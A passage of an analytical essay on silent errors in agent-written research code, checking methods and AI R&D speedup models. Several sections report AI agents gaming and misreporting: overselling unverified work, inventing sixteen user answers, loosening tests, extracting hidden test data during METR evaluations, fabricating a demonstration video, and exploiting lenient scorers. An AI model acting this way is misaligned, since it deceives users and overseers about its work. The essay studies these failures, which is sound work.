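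In a second experiment, Mehta applied the correct fix before the agent started but still gave it the old bug report. The agent should have left the code alone, but in 60–90% of runs, depending on the model, it edited the correct code anyway. If agents behave this way in research, one asked to find out why a correct result looks odd may change code that had no bug.

### Claiming more than the work supports

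An agent can also write sound code but misreport what it did. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* analyzes 8,600 real coding sessions, some from Transluce's own staff and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. Claude Opus 5 read each transcript and judged whether the agent had "oversold" its work, meaning that a reasonable user would get a better impression of it than the evidence supported.

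| Sessions | With overselling | With severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat (4,788) | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own (3,627) | 5.7% | 0.1% |

A session counted if it contained a single unsupported claim, even if the agent corrected it later. In one mild case, the agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen the link. In a severe case, the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up all sixteen answers and saved them as the user's decisions.

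The 34.7% is not an error rate for code, because overselling and silent errors can occur separately. An agent can oversell correct code by reporting passing tests that it never ran, and it can truthfully report that its tests passed when the code is wrong. But overselling can also hide an error from the user, as when an agent sees a test fail and leaves the failure out of its summary.

The sixfold gap between the two sets of sessions is a good reason not to apply either figure to an AI laboratory. The sets differed in users, tasks and models, and Transluce warns against comparing models on this data. About 78% of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, so the headline figure mainly reflects one model from early 2026. A language model also made all the judgements, though a second model challenged the verdicts of severe overselling.

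Transluce also looked for agents that weakened a check on their own work without permission, for example by skipping a required review or loosening a test. This happened in 14.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.7% of Transluce's own. Some of these cases, such as the loosened tests, were reward hacking.

### How cheating changes a time horizon

Reward hacking can distort the measurements that forecasters rely on most. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task did not allow. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

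METR then had to decide how to score these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model's behavior was the same in each case. One reason is that METR has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. Rescoring a few attempts can therefore shift the whole curve. Leaving those attempts out doesn't solve the problem, because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

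METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It thought the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It also noted that the wording of the task and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

An automated grader that checks only the final answer passes both a cheating solution and an honest one with a silent error. But an honest error, made while attempting the intended task, can make a score too high or too low, while cheating almost always makes it too high. If a researcher asks an agent to improve a model's benchmark score and the agent finds a way to train on the test questions, the result looks the same as accidental leakage. But the agent found this method by searching for a higher score, so the problem could get worse as agents become better at finding such methods.

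### Comparisons with people

Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort by a researcher named Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the original code and succeeded with 162, or 64%. On Salunkhe and colleagues' own benchmark, RECLAIM, the best agent succeeded with 15% of the papers that had no released code. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Raff worked on different papers under different conditions and nobody attempted the RECLAIM tasks by hand. Raff's failures also weren't necessarily his own mistakes, since some papers leave out essential details or are wrong.

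The best-known figure for mistakes in the numbers human researchers report comes from psychology. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that used a program called statcheck to recompute about 250,000 p-values, a common measure of statistical evidence. About half of the papers contained at least one p-value that didn't match the other statistics reported with it. But statcheck detects only one narrow kind of inconsistency, while the audits of agents' papers compare the text with the code and the files behind it. An equally thorough audit of human papers would probably find more problems than statcheck did.

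The most important rate for AI research code is how often a finished experiment gives a wrong result that its author believes, and it is still unknown. None of these studies measures it for current agents or for people, so they can't show which is more reliable. The 36% from AutoExperiment comes closest, but it covers only old models filling gaps in four papers.

A benchmark like RECLAIM could provide a better estimate if the researchers hid the published result from the agent, as Kim and colleagues did, and gave the same tasks to people. They could then check what share of the experiments each group submitted as correct were wrong.

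## Whether tests, review and repeated experiments catch silent errors

One reply to the silent-error argument is that it hardly matters how often agents' experiments are silently wrong, because a false result will fail when other people build on it or when someone tries it at larger scale.

An AI laboratory might test ideas on small models, try the best ones in a larger run, and use only those that still help in its next major model. If a silent error makes a useless change look good in a small experiment, the larger run shows no gain and the researchers drop the change, having wasted one run. If that is typical, checking the code of every small experiment could take more time than the errors waste. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a similar approach to software, in which people ask what context the model was missing instead of whether anyone read the code. He adds that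 the model must have ways to check its own work from end to end.

Researchers do find faults after the fact, though not always quickly. BLOOM's developers took ten days to notice that their copies were diverging, and the gradient-accumulation fault remained for about three years after someone first noticed it.

### When later work can expose an error

Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated Alignment is Harder than You Think*, accept that iteration corrects undetected errors in most fields, because later research or the behaviour of a real system often exposes them. This works only if later research turns out differently when the earlier result was wrong, and if failures do little enough harm that researchers can learn from them.

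Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this holds for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A company deciding whether to release a model might combine the results of many experiments into a safety assessment. If silent errors make the assessment too optimistic, the company may release a misaligned model and discover the mistake only as a result. A failed training run wastes computing time, but Bowkis and colleagues think a failed release could be catastrophic.

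The contrast is less sharp for individual experiments. If a researcher claims that a monitoring program detects sabotage by a model, colleagues can safely and repeatedly try to get past it. The worry is strongest for behaviour that might appear only when a model could do serious damage, since nobody can safely create that situation to test it.

Bowkis and colleagues also call writing the code for an experiment a "crisp" task, meaning that its result is easy to check, though they acknowledge that such tasks involve many judgement calls about details. The label fits programming contests, where the organizers already have the right outputs, much better than it fits new experiments, which usually have no test oracle.

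### Errors that iteration leaves in place

More generally, repeating and refining any experiment removes an error only if the error affects something the researcher looks at, such as a test, a score or a training curve. An error in how the score is calculated can persist, and a search for higher scores will favour the methods whose scores it inflates.

Suppose a researcher compares two new training methods, A and B, with a baseline on 1,000 questions. The scoring program should count unanswered questions as wrong, but it skips them and divides by the number of answers it found. Method A makes the model leave hard questions blank.

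| | Baseline | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Right answers | 600 | 560 | 640 |
| Reported score | 60% | 70% | 64% |
| True score | 60% | 56% | 64% |

If the model in a test answers every question, the test passes. Method A is worse than the baseline and method B is the only real improvement, but A appears to beat the baseline by ten points and B by four, so the researcher gives A the larger run and B nothing.

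If the researcher scores the larger run with the same program, A will probably look good again, because the larger run repeats the error. If the researcher uses a separately written program, A falls below the baseline and the researcher drops it. That corrects the false success, but nobody has a reason to go back to B, since researchers usually run further tests only on methods they promote.

Researchers may also look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them than when they get the gain they hoped for. Because everybody expects an unfashionable idea to fail, researchers can easily miss a bug that causes the failure.

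This habit could direct the checking to the wrong place. Suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work, and silent errors reverse the outcome of 5% of the experiments. The laboratory would see 140 apparent successes, 45 of them false, and 860 apparent failures, only 5 of them false. Rechecking the successes is clearly the better use of time here, unless losing a good idea does far more harm than accepting a bad one.

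The objection's claim about researchers' habits, however, is a hypothesis based on intuition rather than measurement. A sensible laboratory will also check its successes, repeating a small experiment before spending a month of computing time on the result, and competitors may try to reproduce it. People who write their own code face the same problem, so the objection shows that iteration is imperfect but not that agents make it worse.

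Even if the objection is right, other kinds of check may catch more silent errors for the same effort than having people read and understand all important research code. Reading would probably expose the skipped questions in the example, but in Wen and colleagues' checks of training frameworks, comparison with a trusted reference exposed far more silent problems than reading the code did.

### Tests that agents write themselves

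Agents can write tests almost as easily as they write code. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examines a project in which Claude wrote everything, including the tests. The 21,000-line program recovers the format of messages that Apple's software sends and stores. Its tests are about as long as the program.

A project's saved history doesn't show errors that an agent makes and fixes before saving. Leith therefore searched the session transcripts for tests that failed and then passed after an edit. He excluded cases where Claude had broken the code on purpose to see whether a test would fail.

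Claude generated code on 105 occasions, and on 15 of them (14.3%) it introduced an error that the tests exposed before it saved the change. Eight of these errors were in the tests, three occurred because Claude had not updated a test after a correct change, and only four were faults in the program.

These figures show that an agent's tests can find its own mistakes, but not what share they find. The four faults the tests caught would be half the total if they missed four others, but only a tenth if they missed 36. Some faults do seem to have got past the tests. One model classified 16 of the project's 210 saved changes as reactions to a problem, and another classified 21. The problems included an outside tool rejecting the program's output and two ways of decoding the same data giving different answers.

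In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu gives a much lower opinion of agents' tests. Everyone he has talked to who cares about testing rates the tests that agents write by default somewhere between worthless and marginally useful. A compiler engineer told him that the tests were "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". The more enthusiastic accounts Luu looked into came from people who had previously done almost no testing.

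Luu also describes an agent that made up its evidence. In 2025 he asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, it named a plausible change, reported that a test had confirmed it, and produced a video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried the same thing by hand and found that the video came from an artificial environment the agent had built to show the failure.

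Luu's evidence is the experience of one programmer and his acquaintances, and it doesn't really contradict Leith's. Tests can catch a slip in 4% of cases and still miss most of the harder faults. An agent that has misunderstood a task is likely to put the same misunderstanding into the test. If it believes the loss for a batch is the average of the averages, it will expect 2 where the right answer is 1.2, and the faulty code will pass. The choice of test input can also hide a mistake, as when an agent tests list-reversing code on a list that reads the same in both directions.

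### Rules that should hold for every input

A property-based test checks a rule that the program should obey for every valid input, using a tool that generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. The tester doesn't need to know the right output for each input, so the method is useful when there is no oracle. For the accuracy program described earlier, one rule is that changing the batch size must not change the result. The faulty version gives 37.5% for the ten questions with a batch size of 8 and 60% with a batch size of 10, so the tester can see that it breaks the rule without knowing which figure is right.

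In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that works out such rules itself. It reads a function's code, name and documentation, proposes rules, and writes and runs tests for them. It then considers whether a failure is a real bug and whether a pass is meaningful. In one run, a test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed errors. The agent noticed, removed the wrapper and found a bug.

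The agent's best-known find was a bug in NumPy, a library that much scientific software uses for numerical work. The function `numpy.random.wald` draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, whose values are always positive. The agent tested for this and found that the function sometimes returned negative numbers. A simulation that used the function could have run normally with a few impossible values.

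The cause was subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which left mostly rounding error. The agent's proposed fix was wrong, so the researchers traced the cause themselves and wrote a new formula. The formula reduced the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude, and NumPy's maintainers accepted it.

The agent also raised many false alarms. It produced 984 reports on more than 100 packages, and Maaz and colleagues selected 50 of the reports to review. Of those, 56% described valid bugs and 32% described valid bugs worth reporting. After a model ranked all the reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid. In a later phase, expert reviewers spent an average of an hour on each high-priority report. At that pace, if 56% of reports were valid, each valid bug would take nearly two hours of expert time.

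The agent raised one false alarm about a function that calculates the date of Easter. It assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday, but the function returned other days for some years when using the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the two calendars differ. Only someone who knows what a program is for can decide whether such a rule is right, and in a new experiment the researcher who designed it may be the only person who knows.

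With the right rules, this method could catch several of the errors described earlier. Examples of such rules are that adding a full stop to a reply shouldn't change its score, different learning rates should produce different weights, and no test question should appear in the training data. But somebody has to think of each rule. These checks also wouldn't reveal that a researcher had tuned the new method and left the baseline at its default setting, because the program is doing what the researcher asked.

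Luu's experience with random testing is similar. On most projects, a random-testing program written by an agent finds real, often serious bugs within minutes, but it leaves out basic cases that even a person in a hurry would include. Telling the agent how to vary and combine inputs isn't enough to fix this, and instructions that do work depend heavily on the user's guidance. He has not managed to build a loop of agents that keeps improving software without outside feedback, such as occasional human advice or user reports.

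Luu is still comfortable releasing code that no person has reviewed. He previously worked at Centaur, a processor company that had no code review by default and almost no handwritten tests, yet released fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Centaur constantly ran tests, most of them newly generated, on about 1,000 machines, and it had about as many test engineers as designers. He estimates that testing took 55% of the company's effort. Centaur's engineers also knew much more about the right output than a researcher with a new experiment does, because a new processor has to run existing software correctly.

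### Comparing new code with a trusted result

Comparing a program's output with an independent reference, such as an older program's output, can expose errors that nobody thought to write a rule about. OpenAI's field report on scientific software found agents most effective when people could check their output this way. But one of its case studies shows how a faulty program can pass such a comparison.

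Andrew Bai and Andrew Ho used GPT-5.2 to rewrite bayesm, a statistics package that marketing researchers use to estimate how preferences vary between customers. The package estimates each quantity by drawing many thousands of random samples of it and summarizing them. Two correct versions will draw different samples, so Bai and Ho compared the samples' averages and counted a difference of more than 0.25 standard deviations as a failure.

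The basic rewrite passed and ran at least 2.3 times faster than the original. Bai and Ho estimated that an engineer needed under five hours to guide the AI model. They then had agents add sampling methods that the original package lacked. These also passed at first, on simulated data for a model of customer choice, where the largest difference was only 0.095. The new methods didn't settle on a stable answer for a second kind of model.

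The cause was a function that returned one divided by the variance when it should have returned approximately the variance. The samplers use this value to take larger steps for quantities that vary more. If two quantities both have a variance of 4, the function returns 0.25 for both. The steps are too small by the same factor, and the program's automatic adjustment of step size corrects this. If the variances are 4 and 1, the function returns 0.25 and 1, so the quantity that needs larger steps gets smaller ones. The quantities in the first model all varied by similar amounts, which hid the fault.

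The comparison of averages missed another fault, in how one of the new samplers chose its path, because this fault distorted a measure of how customers' preferences vary together. Bai and Ho found it with simulation-based calibration, which creates an oracle by starting from known answers. The tester picks a true value at random, simulates data from it, runs the sampler on those data and records where the true value ranks among the samples. Over many repetitions, a correct sampler produces every rank about equally often. The faulty sampler's ranks were skewed to one side until the repair.

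The project's other extension allowed more complicated links between customers' characteristics and their preferences. The rewritten version's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, but 11 of its 14 average coefficients differed by more than the 0.25 limit. Somebody who had checked only the correlation would probably have accepted the rewritten version.

The comparison can also be faulty. In another case from the field report, an audit of a genetics program gave a false alarm because of how it had sampled the data, and the agent changed the program in response. The contributors reported their own results in all these cases, and OpenAI did not independently reproduce every one, so the reports are better evidence of how checks fail than of how often they fail.

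A new experiment as a whole has no known correct result to compare against, but parts of it often do. Before comparing a new method with a baseline, a researcher can check that the baseline reaches its published score. In the earlier example, a baseline that scored 60% instead of 70% would have looked suspicious whether the cause was a misnamed setting or a lack of tuning. Researchers can also plant a known answer, for instance by copying 50 test questions into the training data and checking that their search for duplicates finds all 50. Such a search takes little computing time, whereas simulation-based calibration needs many complete runs, which is practical for a statistics package but rarely for an experiment that trains a large model.

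### Agents that report faults

An agent may notice a fault that its user has missed. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which agents look for better solutions to problems that a program can score. For the main experiments, Ganesan chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs with an AI assistant. The agents exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within one round of the search.

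In two of the four incidents, the agents described the exploit in their own reports before Ganesan found it in the scores. In one task, the goal was to build the smallest model that could add ten-digit numbers, measured by its number of adjustable values. An agent replaced four of those values with fixed numbers in the program, so the scorer no longer counted them, and claimed that its model had only one. It disclosed this when asked about risks for reviewers. In a search for planets in telescope data, an agent wrote in its notebook that some kinds of claim earned unlimited credit, and then submitted 279 such claims.

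The agents also reported mistakes in the material they were given. One noticed that two files in a benchmark were identical, and two found that a checking program crashed because it still contained placeholders. Reading an agent's notes is therefore an easy way to find some errors, but Ganesan would have missed half of the exploits if he had relied on it. He did not search the transcripts systematically, so there may have been other exploits.

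In three further runs, agents handled everything from choosing the problem to writing the report, and other agents checked their work. In the first run, an agent set out to beat a record of 215, but an auditing agent found that a public leaderboard already listed 223. Without the audit, the system could have rediscovered a known solution and reported it as a new record. The two audits and a final independent check cost $2.09 of the run's $9.86.

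The second run had an error that every check missed. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. An agent set up the scale backwards, so fewer comparisons earned a lower score:

| Comparisons | Score |
|---|---|
| 186 (starting solution) | 1.000 |
| 180 (record) | 0.455 |
| 179 (would have been a new record) | 0.364 |

The system checked that the scoring program gave the stated values for known cases, but not that better solutions scored higher. The auditing agent interpreted the scale as its author intended. It also tried 23 invalid solutions, and the program rejected all of them. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that two scores disagreed but didn't find out why.

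The search never found a solution with 179 comparisons, so the mistake did no harm. If it had found one, the system would have treated the new record as a worse result and left it out of the report, as with method B in the earlier example. Ganesan had made the same mistake himself on a chip-design task, but noticed it before any agent started work. In both cases, checking that a known good solution scored better than a worse one would have exposed the mistake.

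An agent's explanation of a fault also needs checking. In Leith's project, two models checked Claude's statements against the code and its history, and a person checked a sample of their verdicts. About 94% of Claude's simple factual claims were right, compared with about 90% of its diagnoses of a problem's cause. More than a fifth of its replies contained at least one error, even without counting its proposed fixes. In one, Claude told the user that a missing file existed only in Claude's own environment, then looked there and couldn't find the file, which had never existed.

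### Choosing and combining checks

The checks differ in what they can find and in what they cost:

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-written example tests | Slips in cases with known answers | Misunderstandings shared by the code and the test | Agent time |
| Property-based tests | Wrong averages, fragile scoring, duplicates | Violations of rules nobody thought of | Up to an hour of expert time per report |
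| Comparison with a reference | Changed results, weak baselines | Errors in the reference, or in quantities nobody compares | Building the comparison and running both versions |
| Planted answers | Bias in new methods, checks that don't work | Problems that occur only in real data | Anything from one quick test to many full runs |
| Review by a person or another agent | Outdated records, unfair comparisons, admitted shortcuts | Assumptions the reviewer shares | A few dollars for an agent, or a person's reading time |
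| Larger or later experiments | Gains that don't last | Good ideas already rejected, faults in reused scoring code | The computing time of the larger run |

Several checks help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose silent errors affect 40 experiments and each of two checks would catch half of them. About 10 would go undetected if the checks miss errors independently, but 20 would if both miss the same ones. In that case, the second check makes researchers more confident without finding anything new. Mehta found that a model's repeated wrong fixes for a bug tend to resemble each other, so code, tests and a review from one model may well miss the same errors.

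Checking against a different kind of evidence seems safer than switching to a different model, though that might help too. Several agents with separate instructions missed the reversed score, but scoring a known solution would have exposed it immediately, because the result would have been worse than expected. Agents can run such comparisons with little effort, though a researcher still has to decide which results should agree and by how much.

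## How each kind of shortfall enters a calculation of research speed

Checks take time, and so do the errors they miss and the untidy code that somebody has to edit later. Adding up the hours lost to each gives a rough idea of which one reduces a research speedup most. The formula below and all its inputs are made up for illustration.

### Hours per experiment

Human hours per experiment = specifying + checking + *m* + *p* × [*d* × *R* + (1 − *d*) × *L*]

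Here *m* is the extra time that people later spend because the code is hard to maintain. The chance of a silent error is *p*, and *d* is the share of those errors that somebody catches early, before anyone relies on the result. A caught error takes *R* hours to repair, and an uncaught one wastes *L* hours. (The letters *d* and *p* had other meanings in the formula for when cleaning up pays.)

Suppose a researcher needs half an hour to specify an experiment for an agent and an hour to check its work, and the untidy code costs another half hour later. One experiment in five has a silent error. The researcher catches half of these errors, a repair takes an hour, and an uncaught error wastes 20 hours:

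0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 × [0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20] = 4.1 hours

Without an agent, the same researcher takes eight hours, makes a silent error in one experiment in ten, and catches 70% of them:

8 + 0.1 × [0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20] = 8.67 hours

The speedup is 8.67 / 4.1, or 2.1. The table shows how it changes if one of the agent's shortfalls disappears or if an uncaught error wastes only two hours.

| | *L* = 20 hours | *L* = 2 hours |
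|---|---|---|
| Agent as described | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| No maintenance burden (*m* = 0) | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Every silent error caught early (*d* = 1) | 3.9 | 3.7 |

When *L* is 20, uncaught errors take up two of the 4.1 hours, so catching them helps far more than tidying the code. When *L* is 2, they take up only 12 minutes, so the half hour of maintenance matters more.

Removing the maintenance burden saves *m* hours, and catching every error saves *p* × (1 − *d*) × (*L* − *R*). The two are equal when

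*L* = *R* + *m* / [*p* × (1 − *d*)] = 1 + 0.5 / 0.1 = 6 hours

With these inputs, the answer to the dispute depends on whether an uncaught error wastes more or less than six hours. It wastes more if a colleague spends a day building on a wrong figure, but probably less if a researcher tries something out and discards it the same afternoon.

But the six-hour crossover depends heavily on the other inputs. The next table gives the crossover for several values of *m* and of *p* × (1 − *d*), the share of experiments with an uncaught error.

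| Maintenance burden | 2% uncaught | 10% uncaught | 20% uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 6 hours | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 30 minutes | 26 hours | 6 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 2.5 hours | 126 hours | 26 hours | 13.5 hours |

The two arguments can also both be right. For a script that nobody will open again, *m* is already close to zero, as in the short-lived-code argument. With *L* = 20, the speedup is then 2.4, and catching every error would raise it to 5.1.

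Some AI research has a very low *L*. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a project by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tried about 700 changes to the training program of a small language model over two days. Each training run took about five minutes and ended with a score. About 20 of the changes helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. A change that failed because of a bug wasted a few minutes of machine time and hardly any of Karpathy's time. But the waste is this small only if the score is right, since a fault in the scoring could affect the choice among all 700 changes.

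### Code that many people share

In the earlier example of an untidy data-loading program, 30 researchers each lost five minutes, so *m* was 2.5 hours. If the other inputs stay the same and *L* is 20, the speedup falls to 1.4. Removing the maintenance burden would raise it to 2.4, while catching every error would raise it only to 2.1. Untidiness therefore now reduces the speedup more than silent errors do.

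However, an uncaught error in shared code wastes everyone's time. If each of the 30 researchers loses two hours to it, *L* is 60. The agent's change then takes up 10.1 hours of the group's time on average, compared with 9.87 for a person's, so the agent slightly slows the group down. Removing the maintenance burden would give a speedup of 1.30, and catching every error would give 2.35.

The number of users has little effect on whether silent errors or untidiness is the bigger problem, because more users increase the time lost to both. With 30 users who each make one edit, silent errors become the bigger problem once an uncaught error wastes about 52 minutes of each user's time. With 300 users, the threshold is about 50 minutes. The number of edits per user matters more. If each of the 30 users edits the program ten times, an uncaught error has to waste more than eight hours of each user's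 time to outweigh the untidiness. A program that people run all the time but seldom change therefore needs careful checks most, and one that they constantly change also needs tidying.

Even heavily used code can contain errors that nobody has found. *TTrace* covers 11 known silent bugs in two widely used libraries for training large models, and a test of the libraries' latest stable releases found three more, which NVIDIA confirmed.

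### Catching more errors takes longer

The speedup of 3.9 assumed that the researcher could catch every error without spending longer on checks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher, offers a way to drop that assumption. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of having found an error after *V* hours is

*d* = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. If one hour of checking catches half the errors, κ is about 1.44 hours, and each further hour catches half of those that remain. Putting this into the formula gives:

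| Hours of checking | Errors caught | Speedup, *L* = 20 | Speedup, *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 88% | 1.9 | 1.9 |

With *L* = 20, the best checking time is about 1.4 hours, which gives a speedup of 2.15. This is barely more than the speedup from one hour of checking and far below 3.9. With *L* = 2, the researcher does best not to check at all.

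Lijo shows that a researcher who chooses the best checking time lets through errors at the rate κ / (*L* − *R*), however often the agent makes them. In the example, this rate is 7.6% of experiments. If the agent's error rate falls from 20% to 10%, the researcher checks for an hour less and the speedup rises to 2.9, but 7.6% of experiments still have an uncaught error. The researcher stops checking and gets fewer wrong results only when the agent's own error rate drops below 7.6%. Checks that were twice as fast would give a speedup of 2.8 and halve the rate of uncaught errors to 3.8%.

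These exact results depend on strong assumptions, including a steady search and a researcher who knows the agent's error rate. Lijo found that the results change with other search patterns. Some errors, such as a misunderstanding that the researcher shares with the agent, may also be impossible to find by reading for longer.

A researcher who trusts the agent too much will check too little, and will look faster as a result. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that could look up the nine figures in a short financial brief. When 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure but the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up 7.2 fewer figures on average than when the prompt gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the 40 briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Based on the times the prompt assigned to checks and errors, it saved 21 minutes of checking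 per brief and lost 135 minutes to errors. The test used a single AI model that was given these times in its instructions, so it is weak evidence of how people behave.

Making repairs faster helps less than catching errors sooner. *Ekka* (2026) describes a tool that finds the causes of silent errors in programs for running language models, at about $30 a case. It diagnosed 17 real issues. But if such a tool cut *R* from an hour to nothing, the researcher in the first example would save only six minutes per experiment. The tool would save far more if much of the 20 hours lost to an uncaught error was spent finding the cause.

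Checking also limits the speedup from a perfect agent. The researcher in the example still spends an hour and a half specifying and checking, so the speedup can't exceed 5.8 unless that time falls. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's study of professional tasks, estimated the time for a task as the model's time plus the review time, plus the chance that the output isn't good enough multiplied by the time a person needs to do the task. Experts took 404 minutes per task and 109 minutes to review an output, and GPT-5's output beat the expert's 39% of the time. That gives a speedup of 1.12. Lijo calculated that review would limit the speedup to about 3.6 even if no output needed fixing. The formula has no term for errors that the reviewer misses, so the true figures could be lower.

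If each uncaught error wastes enough time, the agent saves none overall. In the first example, the agent saves 5.97 hours per experiment before counting uncaught errors, but adds 0.07 uncaught errors, so the saving disappears at *L* = 5.97/0.07, or about 85 hours. Lijo calls this threshold the break-even defect cost and calculated it for an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model did badly at it. Consultants with GPT-4 finished in 26 to 31 minutes instead of 38, but gave the right answer only 60–71% of the time, compared with 84.5% without it. Using the model saved time only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to correct.

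### From a time horizon to hours

A time horizon gives forecasters little to put into this formula. In METR's January 2026 note on time horizons, Thomas Kwa called for timings that would supply the hours for specifying and checking. The formula would still need another term for waiting time that people can't use for anything else. The losses from maintenance and uncaught errors often come weeks later, so a recording of the original task would miss them.

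A time horizon depends on how often the agent fails its tests, which is at best a rough guide to *p*. It gives no information about *m* or *L*, and it gives no value for *d* because it doesn't measure how easily a researcher could spot the failures.

Kwa also warned that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if people have to step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and each take more work. In the example with an hour of checking, halving *p* from 20% to 10% raises the speedup from 2.1 to 2.8 if nothing else changes. If the remaining errors are harder to spot and the researcher catches only a quarter of them, the speedup rises only to 2.5, about half the improvement.

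Kwa's remark that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% also fits the calculation. With κ at 1.44 hours, a researcher can sensibly stop checking at a 2% error rate if an uncaught error wastes less than about 73 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 2% would take about 150 checked experiments in a row without an error. Showing that it is no higher than 1% would take about 300, roughly the number of tasks METR thinks it would need in each range of lengths to measure a 99% time horizon.

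### Work that nobody delegates, and wasted runs

So far, the calculation has covered only the experiments that a researcher gives to an agent. Researchers also read, discuss and decide what to try next. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) calculates the overall speedup as 1 / (1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of tasks that AI has automated, assuming that those tasks no longer delay anyone. Its guess for January 2026 was an *f* between 25% and 50%, which gives a speedup of 1.33 to 2.

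The agent in the example still needs 4.1 hours of human time per experiment, so the formula needs a small change. If experiments take half of a researcher's working time and the agent speeds them up 2.1 times, the researcher's overall speedup is

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 2.1) = 1.36

This assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. METR (2026) pointed out that people shift towards the tasks that AI has sped up, so the gain in value is usually larger than the time saved on their old tasks. With METR's illustrative measure of value, which weights both kinds of work equally, the gain would be the square root of 2.1, or about 1.45. Using the new mix of tasks would give 1.56, but that is probably too high, because some of the new tasks are ones nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

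The other limit is computing power. Suppose each experiment needs one run, and each uncaught error leads to three further runs before anyone notices. Of every 100 experiments by the agent, ten have uncaught errors, so 130 runs give 90 valid results. Of every 100 by the researcher alone, three do, so 109 runs give 97. With the same machines, the agent's experiments would yield 22% fewer valid results than the researcher's.

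Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall speedup of research and development is roughly the labour speedup to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. The last column below shows the result for the example with *L* = 20, treating the wasted runs as lost computing power.

| | Delegated experiments | All of a researcher's work | Research as a whole |
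|---|---|---|---|
| Agent as described | 2.1 | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| No maintenance burden | 2.4 | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| Every silent error caught early | 3.9 | 1.60 | 1.36 |

The speedups shrink at every step. For research as a whole, tidier code adds only about 2%, while catching every error adds more than a quarter. Uncaught errors use up machine time as well as people's time, whereas untidy code mostly uses up people's time. Accounting for computing power can reverse the earlier result for *L* = 2. If an uncaught error wastes two hours of human time and no run except its own, catching every error gives an overall speedup of 1.30, compared with 1.27 for removing the maintenance burden. The difference is small and Greenblatt's exponents are estimates, but a laboratory short of machines has good reason to worry about silent errors even when they take up little of its staff's time.

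### Feedback into the next model

If better AI speeds up AI research, and that research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, for this to continue without growth in staff or computing power, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The index measures AI capability by combining the results of many benchmarks.

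The 15% comes from two rough estimates. The first is that a 1% increase in research effort produces a 1% increase in the efficiency of AI algorithms, since both have been growing about threefold a year. The second is that multiplying efficiency by *e* (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

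For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues took Anthropic engineers' estimate that Claude had made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points over the period, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. They thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, and noted that the gain for research as a whole tends to be smaller than the gain on people's tasks.

Uncaught errors could make such an estimate too high, because people can't easily report time they don't yet know they have lost. In the first example, a researcher who left out the losses from uncaught errors would report a speedup of 3.8 instead of 2.1. Over 16 points, a speedup of 2.1 is only about 5% per point. The example doesn't show that Anthropic's engineers made this mistake, but the mistake would be large enough to matter.

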